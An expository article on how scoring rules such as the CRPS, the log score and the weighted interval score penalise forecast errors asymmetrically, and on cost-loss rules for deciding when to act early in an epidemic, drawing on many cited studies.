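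Buchweitz and colleagues prove that, for every score in the table except the log score, the direction is the same in any scale family, meaning any set of distributions that differ only by stretching. The proof for the CRPS takes two steps. First, the excess score is the area under the squared difference between the forecast's cumulative distribution and the true one, so swapping forecast and truth doesn't change it. Reporting 40 when the truth is 20 therefore has the same penalty as reporting 20 when the truth is 40. Second, the CRPS is measured in patients, so halving both numbers in the second case, to a report of 10 and a truth of 20, halves the penalty. When the truth is 20, reporting 40 therefore has exactly twice the penalty of reporting 10.

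The quadratic score permits the same swap, but it uses densities, which are measured per patient. Halving every number therefore doubles its penalty and reverses the result.

The direction of the log score's asymmetry depends on the family of distributions. Buchweitz and colleagues analyse exponential families, whose densities have the form h(x) × exp(ηT(x) − A(η)) with a parameter η. When η is positive, the log score penalises overestimating η more heavily than underestimating it if η³ × A″(η) increases with η, and less heavily if it decreases. It increases for normal, exponential and gamma distributions of varying scale. In these families, a higher η means a smaller spread, so the score penalises a forecast that is too narrow more heavily than one that is too wide.

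There are exceptions. For the Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, the two penalties are equal. For Poisson counts, the log score penalises overestimating the rate more heavily than underestimating it. If the true rate is 100 patients, the excess score is 30.7 for a forecast of 200 and 19.3 for a forecast of 50.

If a forecast has the right shape and spread but the wrong location, all of these scores except the log score penalise it equally for being too high or too low by the same amount. The log score does too when the distribution is symmetric. In their discussion of simulated data, Buchweitz and colleagues twice reverse the direction of the log score's asymmetry, once for spread and once for location in skewed distributions. Both look like slips, because they contradict the formulas.

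### The evidence from real forecasts

Buchweitz and colleagues looked for these effects in three sets of forecasts. The first was the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, where dozens of teams predicted weekly deaths in each US state, one to four weeks ahead, from April 2020 to March 2023. Among ten leading teams, the four with the widest forecasts ranked two places higher on average under the log score than under the CRPS, while the four with the narrowest ranked 1.75 places higher on average under the CRPS. One team, CovidComplete, was sixth under the log score and second under the CRPS. The Hub's combined forecast came first under both.

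They also gave all the Hub's forecasts the same mean and spread, then varied both. The CRPS again penalised too much spread more heavily than too little, and the log score did the reverse. The log score was also lower for forecasts shifted down than for those shifted up by the same amount, probably because forecasts of deaths have a long upper tail.

The second set came from the M5 Uncertainty Competition, in which almost 900 teams predicted nine quantiles of retail sales. The organisers published the forecasts of the top 50. Among the leading teams, wide forecasts again did better under the log score, and narrow forecasts did better under the CRPS.

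These rankings are consistent with the theory but do not isolate the effect of spread, because the teams differ in many other ways. The teams in both sets submitted quantiles, so Buchweitz and colleagues had to fill in the densities between and beyond those quantiles. The log score is sensitive to how they did this in the tails.

In their third and cleaner test, they compared summer maximum temperatures from 30 climate models with observations at 3,055 places from 1950 to 2014, after shifting each model's distribution to match the observed mean. Where a model's spread was too large by some factor, they made it too small by the same factor, and vice versa. For all 30 models, the average CRPS improved when forecasts that were too wide were made too narrow, and the average log score improved when forecasts that were too narrow were made too wide.

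The theorems do not show that the CRPS generally produces overconfident forecasts, because they compare errors of equal factors, and a modeller fitting a forecast does not choose between such errors. *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025) cites studies in which fitting by CRPS instead of the log score gave sharper and better calibrated forecasts when the model was wrong.

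Averaging scores over places of different size also distorts comparisons between forecasters. Suppose one forecaster is better in a small town and another is better by the same proportion in a city. Buchweitz and colleagues show that the city specialist wins under the CRPS, the town specialist wins under the quadratic score, and they tie under the log score. For the same reason, a team can improve its average CRPS by not submitting forecasts for large places. Missing forecasts are common. In one evaluation of COVID-19 forecasts, only 28 of 71 teams had submitted full forecasts for at least 60% of the weeks.

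A weighted CRPS gives some thresholds more influence than others, but Buchweitz and colleagues prove that no weighting makes its penalties symmetric for errors of both spread and location. Organisers therefore have to decide which errors matter. *ScoringBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict from tables of data, recommends choosing the score and its weights to suit the parts of the distribution that matter to the application, such as the tails.

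### Can a forecaster gain by hedging?

Buchweitz and colleagues use these asymmetries to argue that forecasters can sometimes gain by hedging, which means reporting a distribution other than the one they think most likely, in case that one is wrong. In their set-up, a forecaster knows the past distribution exactly but suspects that its scale has changed. A rise in scale by any factor is as likely as a fall by the same factor.

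Suppose the time between admissions has followed an exponential distribution with an average of one hour. Next week the average will be either two hours or half an hour, with equal probability. The forecaster must report an exponential distribution and can choose only its average, s.

Under the log score, the expected score is ln s + 1.25/s, because the overall average time is 1.25 hours. This is lowest at s = 1.25. Under the CRPS, the excess score when the true average is t is

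(s + t)/2 − 2st/(s + t).

Averaging this over t = 2 and t = 1/2 and setting the derivative to zero gives s ≈ 1.14. Under the quadratic score, the excess is 1/(2s) + 1/(2t) − 2/(s + t), and the best report is s ≈ 0.88. So the forecaster should report an average longer than the past average under two of the scores and shorter under the third.

The result for the CRPS is consistent with its heavier penalty on excess spread. That penalty applies when the truth is fixed and the forecast varies, whereas here the forecast is fixed and the truth varies. If the forecaster reports an average of one hour, the excess CRPS is 0.167 when the true average is two hours and 0.083 when it is half an hour. The forecaster therefore gains by moving the forecast towards two hours, where the penalty is larger.

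This does not contradict propriety, because a forecaster who gives each average a probability of one half does not believe in any single exponential distribution. Their honest forecast is an equal mixture of the two exponential distributions. The mixture gives more probability to very short and very long times than an exponential distribution with the same average. The next table gives the expected scores, where lower is better.

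| Report | Log score | CRPS | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past distribution, average 1 | 1.250 | 0.750 | −0.500 |
| Best single exponential | 1.223 | 0.746 | −0.504 |
| Mixture | 1.173 | 0.738 | −0.513 |

The mixture is best under all three scores because the scores are proper. Hedging achieves only about a third of the possible improvement. Buchweitz and colleagues agree that the mixture is optimal, but point out that a forecaster may not know the probabilities needed to construct it. In that case, their theorem for scale families gives the direction in which to hedge, but not the amount. To work out that 1.25 is better than 1.05, the forecaster needs probabilities for the possible averages, which are the same probabilities that define the mixture.

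Hedging to improve a score can also mislead the people who use the forecast. Suppose the hospital's forecaster is sure that mean demand is 100, but thinks the standard deviation is equally likely to be 40 or 10. If the reporting form accepts only a normal distribution, the best standard deviation to report is about 29 under the log score, 23 under the CRPS and 17 under the quadratic score. A bed planner with a cost ratio of nine would then staff 137, 129 or 122 beds, depending on the score, even though the score is unrelated to bed planning. The mixture's 0.9 quantile is 134, which the forecaster could report directly if the form accepted quantiles.

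## When does unequal cost justify acting early in an epidemic?

A health authority should act when the probability of the bad outcome exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent. If the authority can decide later, it should compare the cost of acting with the extra loss from waiting. In a fast-growing epidemic, a short delay can cause a large part of the total loss.

### The cost-loss rule

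Suppose a region has 200 intensive-care beds. Managers must decide whether to prepare for a surge next week by postponing operations and moving staff. Preparing costs C, whether or not the surge comes. If demand exceeds 200 beds and the region has not prepared, it suffers a loss L. Assume for now that preparing prevents the whole loss.

Let p be the probability that demand exceeds 200. Preparing costs C, and not preparing costs p × L on average. Managers should therefore prepare when p × L is greater than C, or

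p > C/L.

If the forecast for demand is normal with mean 160 and standard deviation 30, capacity is 1.33 standard deviations above the mean and the chance of overflow is about 9%. If overflow would cause a loss of €10 million, doing nothing costs about €910,000 on average. Managers should prepare if preparation costs €500,000 (C/L = 0.05), but not if it costs €2 million (C/L = 0.2).

We can also state the rule in terms of quantiles. The chance of overflow exceeds C/L exactly when the chance of staying within capacity is below 1 − C/L, which means the quantile at level 1 − C/L lies above capacity.

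| C/L | Quantile level | Quantile of demand | Cost ratio | Prepare? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 209 | 19 | Yes |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 185 | 4 | No |

As in bed planning, the cost ratio is (L − C)/C, because a missed surge costs L − C more than preparing would have and a false alarm wastes C.

Because L is a fixed sum, the rule ignores how far demand exceeds capacity. In this forecast, an overflow leaves an average of 14 patients without a bed. If each of them adds €700,000 to the loss, the expected loss is about €890,000 and the decisions stay the same. But if an overflow were still 9% likely and left 100 patients without a bed, the expected loss would be €6.4 million, and preparing would be worthwhile even at a cost of €2 million.

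### False alarms, missed actions and reopening

Preparation rarely prevents the whole loss. Parag, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric limits on timely interventions from noisy epidemic data*, use a more general rule with a separate cost for each of four results: a false alarm, a missed action, a correct action and correct inaction. The authority should act when the probability that action is needed reaches

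η = (false alarm − correct inaction) / [(false alarm − correct inaction) + (missed action − correct action)].

If acting costs C whether or not an overflow occurs, failing to act before an overflow costs L, and correct inaction costs nothing, the threshold η reduces to C/L. If preparing prevents only half the loss, a correct action costs C + L/2 and the threshold doubles to 2C/L. At C/L = 0.05, the threshold rises to 0.1, so a 9% chance of overflow no longer justifies preparing.

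Parag and colleagues leave the four costs unspecified so that their results hold for any threshold. They apply the rule to case counts and to the reproduction number, R. Suppose an estimate of R is normal with mean 0.95 and standard deviation 0.1. The epidemic is probably shrinking, but there is a 31% chance that R is above 1. An authority with a threshold of 0.2 should act, because 31% exceeds 20%. Checking the 0.8 quantile of R leads to the same decision, because it is 1.03, which is above 1.

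The rule also covers lifting restrictions, where a false alarm means lifting them too soon and a missed action means keeping them too long. Cao, Damien and colleagues propose a different rule for reopening in *A Bayes Decision Rule to Assist Policymakers during a Pandemic* (2021), and illustrate it with Florida, New York and Texas. They estimate the net benefit per person as the gain in income minus the added costs of deaths and medical care. Under their rule, a state should reopen when the probability of a positive net benefit reaches a threshold T, which policymakers choose.

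The net benefit already includes the harm from reopening too soon. A policymaker who also sets T at 0.9 because deaths are worse than lost income counts that harm twice. A policymaker who dislikes risk could still choose a high T, but the probability of a positive benefit doesn't measure how bad the other 10% of cases would be.

### What changes if the authority can wait

The cost-loss rule assumes the managers must prepare now or not at all. Suppose instead that in a week they will know for certain whether the surge is coming. They can still prepare then at the same cost C, but the delay adds a loss D that late preparation cannot prevent.

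Preparing now costs C. Waiting costs C + D if the surge comes and nothing otherwise, or p × (C + D) on average. So managers should prepare now when

p > C/(C + D).

The rule no longer depends on the total loss L, provided that late preparation is still better than none. With C at €500,000 and D at €2 million, the threshold is 0.2, and managers facing a 9% chance should wait. With D at €8 million, the threshold falls to 0.06 and they should prepare at once. If a week's delay makes preparation useless, the threshold returns to C/L, which is 0.05. The option to wait therefore raises the threshold above C/L, but by less when waiting causes more irreversible harm.

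Being able to stop early also lowers the threshold. If managers can cancel the preparations after a week, a false alarm costs €100,000 instead of €500,000. With D at €2 million, the threshold becomes 0.1/(0.1 + 2), or about 0.05. A 9% chance now justifies starting, although it did not when a false alarm cost €500,000.

So an authority that knows only C and L can't tell whether to act today. It also needs to know how much harm a delay would add and how much of the spending it could still avoid if the threat disappeared.

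### Why a late start usually costs more than an early one

The loss from delay depends on how fast infections spread. Suppose infections double every week until restrictions begin, and the harm is proportional to the number of infections at that point. Restrictions will stay in place until a vaccine arrives on a known date, so starting a week earlier adds one week of restrictions, which causes a loss w.

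The best time to start is when the harm from waiting slightly longer equals the cost of restrictions saved. If the authority starts e weeks after that time, its cost exceeds the minimum by

(w / ln 2) × (2^e − e × ln 2 − 1).

A negative e means starting too early. This is the LINEX loss described earlier, with parameter a equal to the weekly growth rate, ln 2 (about 0.69). The table gives the extra cost as a multiple of w.

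| Size of the error | Too late | Too early | Late cost ÷ early cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.44 | 0.28 | 1.6 |
| 2 weeks | 2.3 | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| 4 weeks | 17.6 | 2.6 | 6.7 |

The cost of acting late relative to acting early rises with the length of the delay, so no single cost ratio applies. An authority that is unsure of the best date should start before its central estimate. If its beliefs about the date are normally distributed, it should start about two days before that estimate when the standard deviation is one week, and about ten days before when it is two weeks.

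This calculation exaggerates the effect of long delays, because growth slows as people become immune. In *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control*, Morris, Rossine and colleagues (2020) account for this slowing with the standard SIR model, which divides a population into susceptible, infectious and recovered people. They ask how to minimise the epidemic's peak when measures can last only a limited time. In their model, with each case initially infecting three others over an average of 14 days, a well-timed 28-day intervention cut the peak from about 30% of the population infected at once to under 15%.

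In some versions, starting a week late barely reduced the peak. Starting a week early allowed a large second wave, but it was smaller than the wave that a late start failed to stop. An authority that starts early also has time to correct its mistake before the peak, while one that starts late does so as the peak arrives.

Morris and colleagues suggest adding weak measures that last much longer than the strong ones. The weak measures may do little to lower the peak by themselves, but they slow growth, so mistiming the strong measures does less harm.

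However, early action may achieve little if it ends too soon. *Time, space and social interactions* argues that a very early lockdown mostly postpones the epidemic, because nearly everyone is still susceptible when it ends. *Welfare economics of managing an epidemic* finds that a costly lockdown is best once infections have risen somewhat, but that an expected vaccine is a reason to start before the peak. The table above assumes a vaccine is coming. Without one, the cost of starting too early would be higher.

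Acting early can be best even when economic costs are high. In a model of COVID-19 in France, *Analysis of the Tradeoff Between Health and Economic Impacts* finds that the best lockdown would have begun by 4 March 2020, about two weeks before the real one, even when economic costs dominated. *Fundamental limits on taming infectious disease epidemics* (2025) also finds early intervention best in many cases. But when its model weighted interventions fifty times as heavily as infections, and the disease spread easily, the best policy introduced measures gradually.

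### Hospital triggers

During COVID-19, many authorities used hospital occupancy to decide when to act. In *Modeling robust COVID-19 intensive care unit occupancy thresholds for imposing mitigation*, Runge, Richardson and colleagues (2022) tested such triggers for Chicago, which had about 516 intensive-care beds available for COVID-19 patients. They simulated two levels of rising transmission, four strengths of response, and responses that began one or seven days after occupancy reached the trigger.

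When transmission rose modestly and measures brought R just below 1, the city had to act by 60% occupancy, or about 310 patients. When transmission rose more steeply, the city had to act by 40%, or about 206 patients, with measures strong enough to bring R below 0.75. Waiting seven days instead of one raised the probability of running out of beds by 10–60%, and stronger measures could not make up for the delay.

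A trigger at 40% occupancy can be reasonable even though more than half the beds are empty, because many of the people who will need those beds over the next few weeks have already caught the virus, and new restrictions come too late to prevent their infections. Policymakers should therefore compare capacity with the number of patients forecast for when the measures take effect, rather than with today's number.

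Runge and colleagues calculate the probability of exceeding capacity but do not weigh it against the cost of restrictions, which they acknowledge can start too early or last too long. To choose a trigger, Chicago would still need to decide what probability it could accept, which depends on C and L under the cost-loss rule.

### Why growth is harder to detect than decline

Authorities see reported cases, not infections. Parag and colleagues examined what happens when they act on a case count crossing an alert level. Let ρ be the share of infections that become reported cases, d the reporting delay and r the rate of exponential growth or decline. In a growing epidemic, reported cases cross the level later than infections do, by

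(1/r) × ln(1/ρ) + d.

In a declining epidemic, reported cases fall below the level earlier than infections do, by

(1/|r|) × ln(1/ρ) − d.

Under-reporting makes the count too low, and the reporting delay makes it out of date. During growth, both postpone the alarm. During decline, under-reporting makes the count cross the threshold earlier and the delay makes it cross later, so the two effects offset each other. If infections double or halve every week, half are reported, and reports take a week, the count crosses the threshold two weeks late during growth and on time during decline.

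The cancellation doesn't always happen. If reports arrived immediately in this example, cases would fall below the level a week before infections did, and the authority might lift restrictions too soon.

Parag and colleagues then simulated 1,000 COVID-19 epidemics in which about 38% of infections were reported, after an average delay of 10.8 days. The average lag was more than six times as long during growth as during decline. Estimating R instead of counting cases reduced the difference but did not remove it.

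They also gave the same noisy data to an algorithm that chooses when to start and end a lockdown by projecting the costs of each option. Compared with perfect data, the noise delayed the start by two to four weeks and the end by less than one week. For Ebola, which spreads more slowly, the delays were four to five weeks and one to two weeks. If infections doubled weekly, a delay of two to four weeks would result in 4 to 16 times as many infections when the lockdown began.

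The researchers conclude that poor data may justify acting proactively while the epidemic is growing, possibly with a lower threshold and more false alarms. This is sound advice for an authority that reacts to raw case counts. However, their formula for η depends only on costs. If a forecaster has already allowed for delays and missing cases in the probability, lowering the threshold for the same reason adds the margin twice. Poor data can still justify a lower threshold if the authority will learn little in the next week, because it then has less reason to wait.

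### Controlling an epidemic with noisy data

The algorithm comes from *Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time* (Beregi and Parag, 2025). At each review, it simulates the next 12 to 14 days under each of three options (no restrictions, social distancing or lockdown) and chooses the one with the lowest expected cost. Social distancing halves R, and lockdown cuts it by 80%.

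The penalties are strongly asymmetric. A day of lockdown adds 0.15 to the loss and a day of distancing adds 0.01. A day on which infections exceed the target by more than half adds 5, about as much as 33 days of lockdown. Any distance from the target, above or below, adds a smaller penalty.

The simulated COVID-19 epidemics had a target of 5,000 new infections a day. With an average reporting delay of 10.5 days and about 30% of infections reported, infections overshot the target about fivefold when the algorithm could change policy every week and about tenfold when it could change policy every two weeks. For Ebola, the overshoot was about threefold with weekly reviews and fourfold with fortnightly ones. The algorithm used each type of restriction for a similar share of the time on both schedules, so the worse results with fortnightly reviews came from poor timing rather than too few restrictions.

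Beregi and Parag compared the algorithm with two simpler policies. One started and ended lockdowns when cases crossed fixed levels, and the other alternated 45 days of lockdown with 9 days without lockdown, regardless of the data. The algorithm generally controlled infections better and at lower cost. But when the average delay reached roughly 10 to 14 days and was nearly the same for every case, the fixed schedule could achieve lower peaks.

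Variable delays did less damage than uniform ones with the same average, because some recent infections still appeared in the data quickly. The fixed schedule could also fail if a new variant emerged, because its designers must know in advance how fast the disease spreads and how well lockdowns work.

The exact overshoots depend on the study's simplifications. The algorithm did not correct for under-reporting or delays, which analysts would try to do in a real epidemic, and the simulations left out immunity from past infection. Lockdown was also assumed to cost 15 times as much as distancing, although some studies suggest a factor of five or six. The study provides stronger evidence that faster data and more frequent reviews help than it does for any particular lockdown policy.

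### The average cost or the 95th percentile?

A cautious authority might not want the strictest policy. *When should lockdown be implemented?* (Doyle, Cumming and colleagues, 2024) compares four strategies in a model of one million people. Each strategy changes restrictions when the number of hospital patients crosses set levels.

| Strategy | Start partial lockdown | Start full lockdown | Ease to partial lockdown | End restrictions |
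|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious easing | 100 | 500 | 150 | 50 |
| Suppression | 100 | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| Slow control | 200 | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| Rapid control | 300 | 450 | 350 | 200 |

Partial lockdown cuts transmission by 40% and full lockdown by 70%. The total cost is a weighted sum of hospital admissions (weight w) and the cost of restrictions (weight 1 − w). The daily cost of restrictions rises with the square of the cut in transmission, so a day of full lockdown costs about three times as much as a day of partial lockdown. A steep penalty applies if patients exceed hospital capacity.

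The main uncertainty was the vaccine, which could arrive between two months and about three years after the start and whose eventual coverage also varied. With an optimistic vaccine forecast and an intermediate w, Suppression did well when the authority minimised the average cost, but less well when it minimised the 95th percentile of cost.

Suppression is worthwhile if a vaccine arrives soon, but if the vaccine is late, the restrictions last for years and prevent few extra hospital admissions. Suppression therefore generally had the widest range of costs, and an authority that worries about bad outcomes may prefer to restrict less.

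That conclusion depends on which bad outcomes the model includes. Doyle and colleagues fixed the severity and transmissibility of the disease when they compared the criteria, so a late or weak vaccine was the only source of very high costs. If the disease itself might turn out much worse than expected, the most expensive cases could be those with too few restrictions, and Suppression might do best at the 95th percentile of cost. They also varied the disease parameters separately and found that the ranking of the strategies' costs changed little, but this does not show which strategy would do best at the 95th percentile if those parameters were uncertain too.

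Hospital capacity also affected which strategies were feasible. All four were feasible with room for 1,250 patients, but Cautious easing and Slow control were not feasible with room for 1,000, because their first waves peaked at 1,052.

### Does uncertainty about the disease justify stronger action?

Uncertainty can justify stronger action even for an authority that is not risk-averse. In *Sensitivity Analysis and Optimization of Stochastic Epidemic Models under Parameter Uncertainty*, Wu and Fu (2026) simulated an epidemic that began with one infection among 1,000 people. The authority in their model minimised the expected number of infections plus the cost of an intervention.

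In the first problem, the planner chose what share of people to vaccinate. The contact rate was either known to be 5, meaning that each case would infect five others if nobody were immune, or uncertain with an average of 5. Uncertainty raised the best vaccination level by up to 2–4%, or 20 to 40 people. In the second problem, the planner chose the contact rate without knowing exactly how many people were immune. This uncertainty lowered the best rate by about 0.05, or roughly half a contact per person over the whole simulation.

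Uncertainty about the parameters made vaccination less effective in many cases. With known parameters, one vaccination prevented up to about 1.4 or 1.5 infections, since it also protected other people. Averaging over uncertain parameters reduced this to between 0.8 and 1.2. But uncertainty makes an extra vaccination more valuable near the level of coverage that just prevents a large outbreak. If the contact rate is known to be 5, that level is 80%, and vaccinating more people brings little benefit. If the rate might be 6 or 7, 80% might be too low.

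At that level, Wu and Fu's planner would pay more per vaccination under uncertainty. The acceptable price was between 4% and 10% of the cost of an infection, depending on the contact rate. The planner is more cautious because of how infections respond to vaccination coverage, not because of risk aversion in the planner's objective. The effect is fairly small, and the study concerns how much to intervene rather than when.

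Accounting for uncertainty about the forecast mean can change the decision in either direction. In the intensive-care example, suppose the uncertainty about the mean of 160 has a standard deviation of 20. Including it raises the chance of overflow from 9% to 13%, so an authority with C/L = 0.1 would now act. But if the mean were 220, above capacity, the same uncertainty would lower the chance of overflow from 75% to 71%, and an authority with very expensive measures and a threshold of 0.73 would decide not to act.

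### The case for waiting

Acting on small probabilities produces many false alarms. If managers prepare whenever the chance of overflow is 9%, they will prepare unnecessarily about ten times for every real surge. Under the cost-loss rule, these false alarms are acceptable as long as C includes all their costs, but some of those costs are easy to miss. Doyle and colleagues left out the harm from cancelled operations and worse mental health, and they note that people may comply less with repeated or long lockdowns.

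Suppose each false alarm reduces trust and makes future measures less effective, at an eventual cost F. Managers should then act when p exceeds (C + F)/(L + F). If C and F are both €500,000 and L is €10 million, the threshold rises from 5% to 9.5%, so a 9% chance of overflow no longer justifies acting.

Waiting can also save money by revealing whether a threat is real. Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe (2018), in *Control fast or control smart*, studied a livestock disease spreading among 1,000 farms. A policymaker can vaccinate any number of farms, but only once, and vaccinating a farm costs 80% as much as losing it to the disease. Each infected farm initially infects 1.5 others on average.

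The average cost was lowest when the policymaker waited 40 days. Waiting helps because the outbreak may die out by itself, and because the policymaker can learn how fast the disease spreads before deciding how many farms to vaccinate. Either reason alone was enough to justify a delay. When the researchers removed the first reason by looking only at outbreaks that lasted at least 50 days without control, the best delay was 28 days. When they instead removed the second by assuming that the policymaker knew the transmission rate from the start, the best delay was 30 days.

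With this reproduction number, an outbreak that starts on one farm dies out by chance about two times in three. Once ten farms are infected, that chance is below 2%, so it soon stops being a reason to wait.

Thompson and colleagues also built an algorithm that decides each week whether to vaccinate or wait. It simulates vaccinating now and at every later date, including the data that would arrive in the meantime, and chooses to vaccinate when doing so now has the lowest expected cost. On average over diseases with a wide range of reproduction numbers, it led to lower costs than vaccinating after a fixed time or a fixed number of infected farms, even when the researchers had chosen the best fixed values in advance. Major outbreaks were also less common.

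The farm model is unusually favourable to waiting. Vaccination is expensive and irreversible, and the policymaker sees every infection and recovery immediately. The outbreak also grows slowly, doubling about every two weeks at first, compared with about every five days in the epidemic that Morris and colleagues modelled. When growth is faster and data arrive late, waiting causes more harm and the policymaker learns less from it.

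Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that withholding treatment from people to learn about a disease also raises ethical problems, but they point out that governments can overreact to human diseases too. In 2009, many countries took expensive measures against H1N1 influenza, which proved far less serious than experts had forecast. We can't conclude from that outcome alone that the measures were a mistake, because acting on a 9% chance will look unnecessary in hindsight 91% of the time.

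## What do the standard scores for epidemic forecasts assume about costs?

The standard score for epidemic forecasts, the weighted interval score (WIS), averages the pinball loss over quantile levels placed symmetrically around the median. High and low misses therefore count equally overall, as if for every user who fears a shortage there were another who fears a surplus just as much. Some organisers compute the WIS on a logarithmic scale instead, which changes which errors and places count most.

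### Why forecast hubs collect quantiles

A forecast hub collects forecasts of the same outcomes from many research teams, in one format, so that its organisers can compare and combine them. FluSight, the influenza forecasting challenge that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run since 2013, used to have teams assign a probability to each range, or bin, in a fixed set. These forecasts were scored with versions of the log score.

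*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) explains that this format did not suit COVID-19 because counts varied too much between places and weeks for a single set of bins to be practical, and teams were working under time pressure. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub instead asked for 23 quantiles, a format that works for five deaths or 5,000. The quantile levels are 0.01 and 0.025, then 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, then 0.975 and 0.99.

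The log score is poorly suited to forecasts reported as quantiles, because organisers have to guess the shape of the tails beyond the outermost quantiles. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has 2% of outcomes fall in those tails, or about one US state or territory every week, and these misses have a large effect on an average log score. FluSight had earlier limited that effect by capping the penalty at 10, but Bracher and colleagues note that the cap made the score improper.

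### How the WIS adds up pinball losses

Two quantiles whose levels are equally far from 0.5 form a central interval. Its ends are l and u, and α is the forecast probability outside it, so the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles give α = 0.2. The interval score is the width u − l, plus 2/α for each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval.

Now add the pinball losses of the two ends, at levels α/2 and 1 − α/2. If the outcome y lies inside the interval, the sum is

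(α/2) × (y − l) + (α/2) × (u − y) = (α/2) × (u − l).

If y lies below l, the sum is

(1 − α/2) × (l − y) + (α/2) × (u − y) = (α/2) × (u − l) + (l − y).

The case above u is the mirror image. In all three cases, the sum is α/2 times the interval score.

The WIS weights each interval score by α/2 and adds half the absolute error of the median, which is the median's pinball loss. With K intervals, it then divides the total by K + 1/2. There are 2K + 1 quantiles, so dividing by half that number gives

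WIS = 2 × (average pinball loss over the submitted levels).

Suppose a forecaster reports 80, 100 and 130 patients at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If 150 patients arrive, the pinball losses are 7, 25 and 18, and the WIS is twice their average, or 33.3. If 60 arrive, the losses are 18, 20 and 7, and the WIS is 30.

The interval form of the score has three parts. One is spread, the weighted width of the interval. The other two combine the penalties for outcomes outside the interval with the error of the median.

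| Outcome | Spread | Overprediction | Underprediction | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3.3 | 0 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
| 60 | 3.3 | 26.7 | 0 | 30.0 |

Both outcomes are 20 patients outside the interval. The higher one scores worse only because it is 50 patients from the median, while the lower one is 40. Beyond the outermost quantiles, each further patient in either direction adds 1 to the score.

The split helps explain why one model beats another. Bracher and colleagues compared two influenza models from the 2016/17 season, whose average WIS values were 0.25 and 0.35 percentage points. Their intervals were similarly wide, so the difference came from outcomes that the second model's intervals missed.

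Readers should check the labels in published formulas, because some are wrong. An outcome below the interval means that the forecast was too high, but *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting from wastewater data, and the supplement to Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, both label the penalty for this case "underprediction".

### From the WIS to the CRPS

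As the number of evenly spaced levels grows, the average in the WIS approaches an average over all levels between 0 and 1, and the WIS approaches the CRPS. The reason is easier to see if the pinball loss at level τ is written as an integral over every value z between the forecast and the outcome, with weight τ if the forecast is too low and 1 − τ if it is too high.

F(z) is the forecast probability of an outcome at or below z. When z is below the observed outcome, each quantile at or below z adds a penalty equal to its level τ. These are the quantiles with levels up to F(z), so the average penalty over all levels is F(z)²/2. When z is above the outcome, the average is similarly (1 − F(z))²/2. Doubling these averages and integrating over z gives the CRPS as defined earlier.

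The hubs' levels are evenly spaced except in the tails, where 0.01, 0.025, 0.975 and 0.99 add extra weight. If the hospital's normal forecast with a standard deviation of 20 is correct, its expected WIS over the 23 levels is 10.1 and its expected CRPS is 11.3. The difference matters little for comparing models. When Bracher and colleagues scored 26 influenza models both ways, the two sets of averages agreed almost perfectly.

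### The users behind the levels

The cost-loss rule links each quantile level to a user with a particular cost ratio. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2015) extends the rule from a yes-or-no decision to a choice of how much protection to buy. If C is the cost of each unit of protection and L is the loss from each unit of unprotected demand, the user's loss from buying the wrong amount is L times the pinball loss at level 1 − C/L.

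The WIS is thus twice the average loss of 23 imaginary users, each acting on a different quantile, with cost ratios from 1/99 to 99. The CRPS replaces these 23 users with a continuous population whose C/L is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Equal weights also assume that the cost of a surplus bed plus the cost of a missing bed is the same for every user, because pinball loss scales each user's two unit costs to add up to 1. Suppose instead that a surplus bed costs each of the three users in the earlier example €100, and a missing bed costs them €11, €100 and €900 respectively. Their combined cost is then about €23,800 if 150 patients arrive and €13,000 if 60 arrive. The first cost is nearly twice the second, but the WIS for the two outcomes differs by only about a tenth.

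Cautious users also have less influence on the score than the number of levels suggests. Four of the 23 levels are at 0.9 or above, but for a correct normal forecast they contribute only about 6% of the expected WIS, and level 0.99 contributes less than half a percent. Organisers can give the upper levels more weight, which matters most when they want to check forecasts of rare extremes.

### When the WIS and the log score disagree

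Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count. Both use a negative binomial distribution, which allows more variation than the Poisson. Forecast F has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and forecast G has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 26.8. The outcome is 190, far above the likely range of either forecast.

| Forecast | Log score | WIS | 0.95 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
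| F | 9.37 | 105.3 | 118 |
| G | 9.69 | 88.9 | 128 |

Lower scores are better, so the two scores give different rankings. The WIS values come from a *Correction* by Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2022), which replaced the slightly lower figures in the original paper without changing the order.

F has the better log score because it gave 190 a probability of about 1 in 12,000, compared with about 1 in 16,000 for G. G has the better WIS because most of its quantiles were closer to 190. A hospital staffed for the 0.95 quantile would have been 72 beds short with F and 62 short with G, so G was the more useful forecast for that hospital.

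Bracher and colleagues suggest that the log score may suit cases where a single badly misguided forecast does great harm. But the log score heavily penalizes any forecast that gave the actual outcome a very low probability, even if that outcome was an unexpectedly quiet week. It is therefore a poor substitute for a loss that penalizes shortages more than surpluses.

### Scoring on a logarithmic scale

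Bosse and colleagues propose taking logarithms of the forecast quantiles and the outcome before computing the WIS. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, this doesn't change the best report at each quantile level, so the score stays proper.

Suppose a region has 100 admissions this week and will have 200 in two weeks. One forecaster expects no growth and predicts 100. Another expects twice the true growth rate and predicts 400. Their absolute errors are 100 and 200, so the natural scale penalises the overestimate twice as heavily. On the logarithmic scale, both errors are ln 2, or 0.69. In general, the error of a point forecast on this scale is the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the length of the forecast period.

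So a score that penalizes overestimates and underestimates of counts equally will penalize underestimating the growth rate less than overestimating it by the same amount. Bosse and colleagues consider this a drawback if the forecaster's main task is to predict how fast an infection is spreading.

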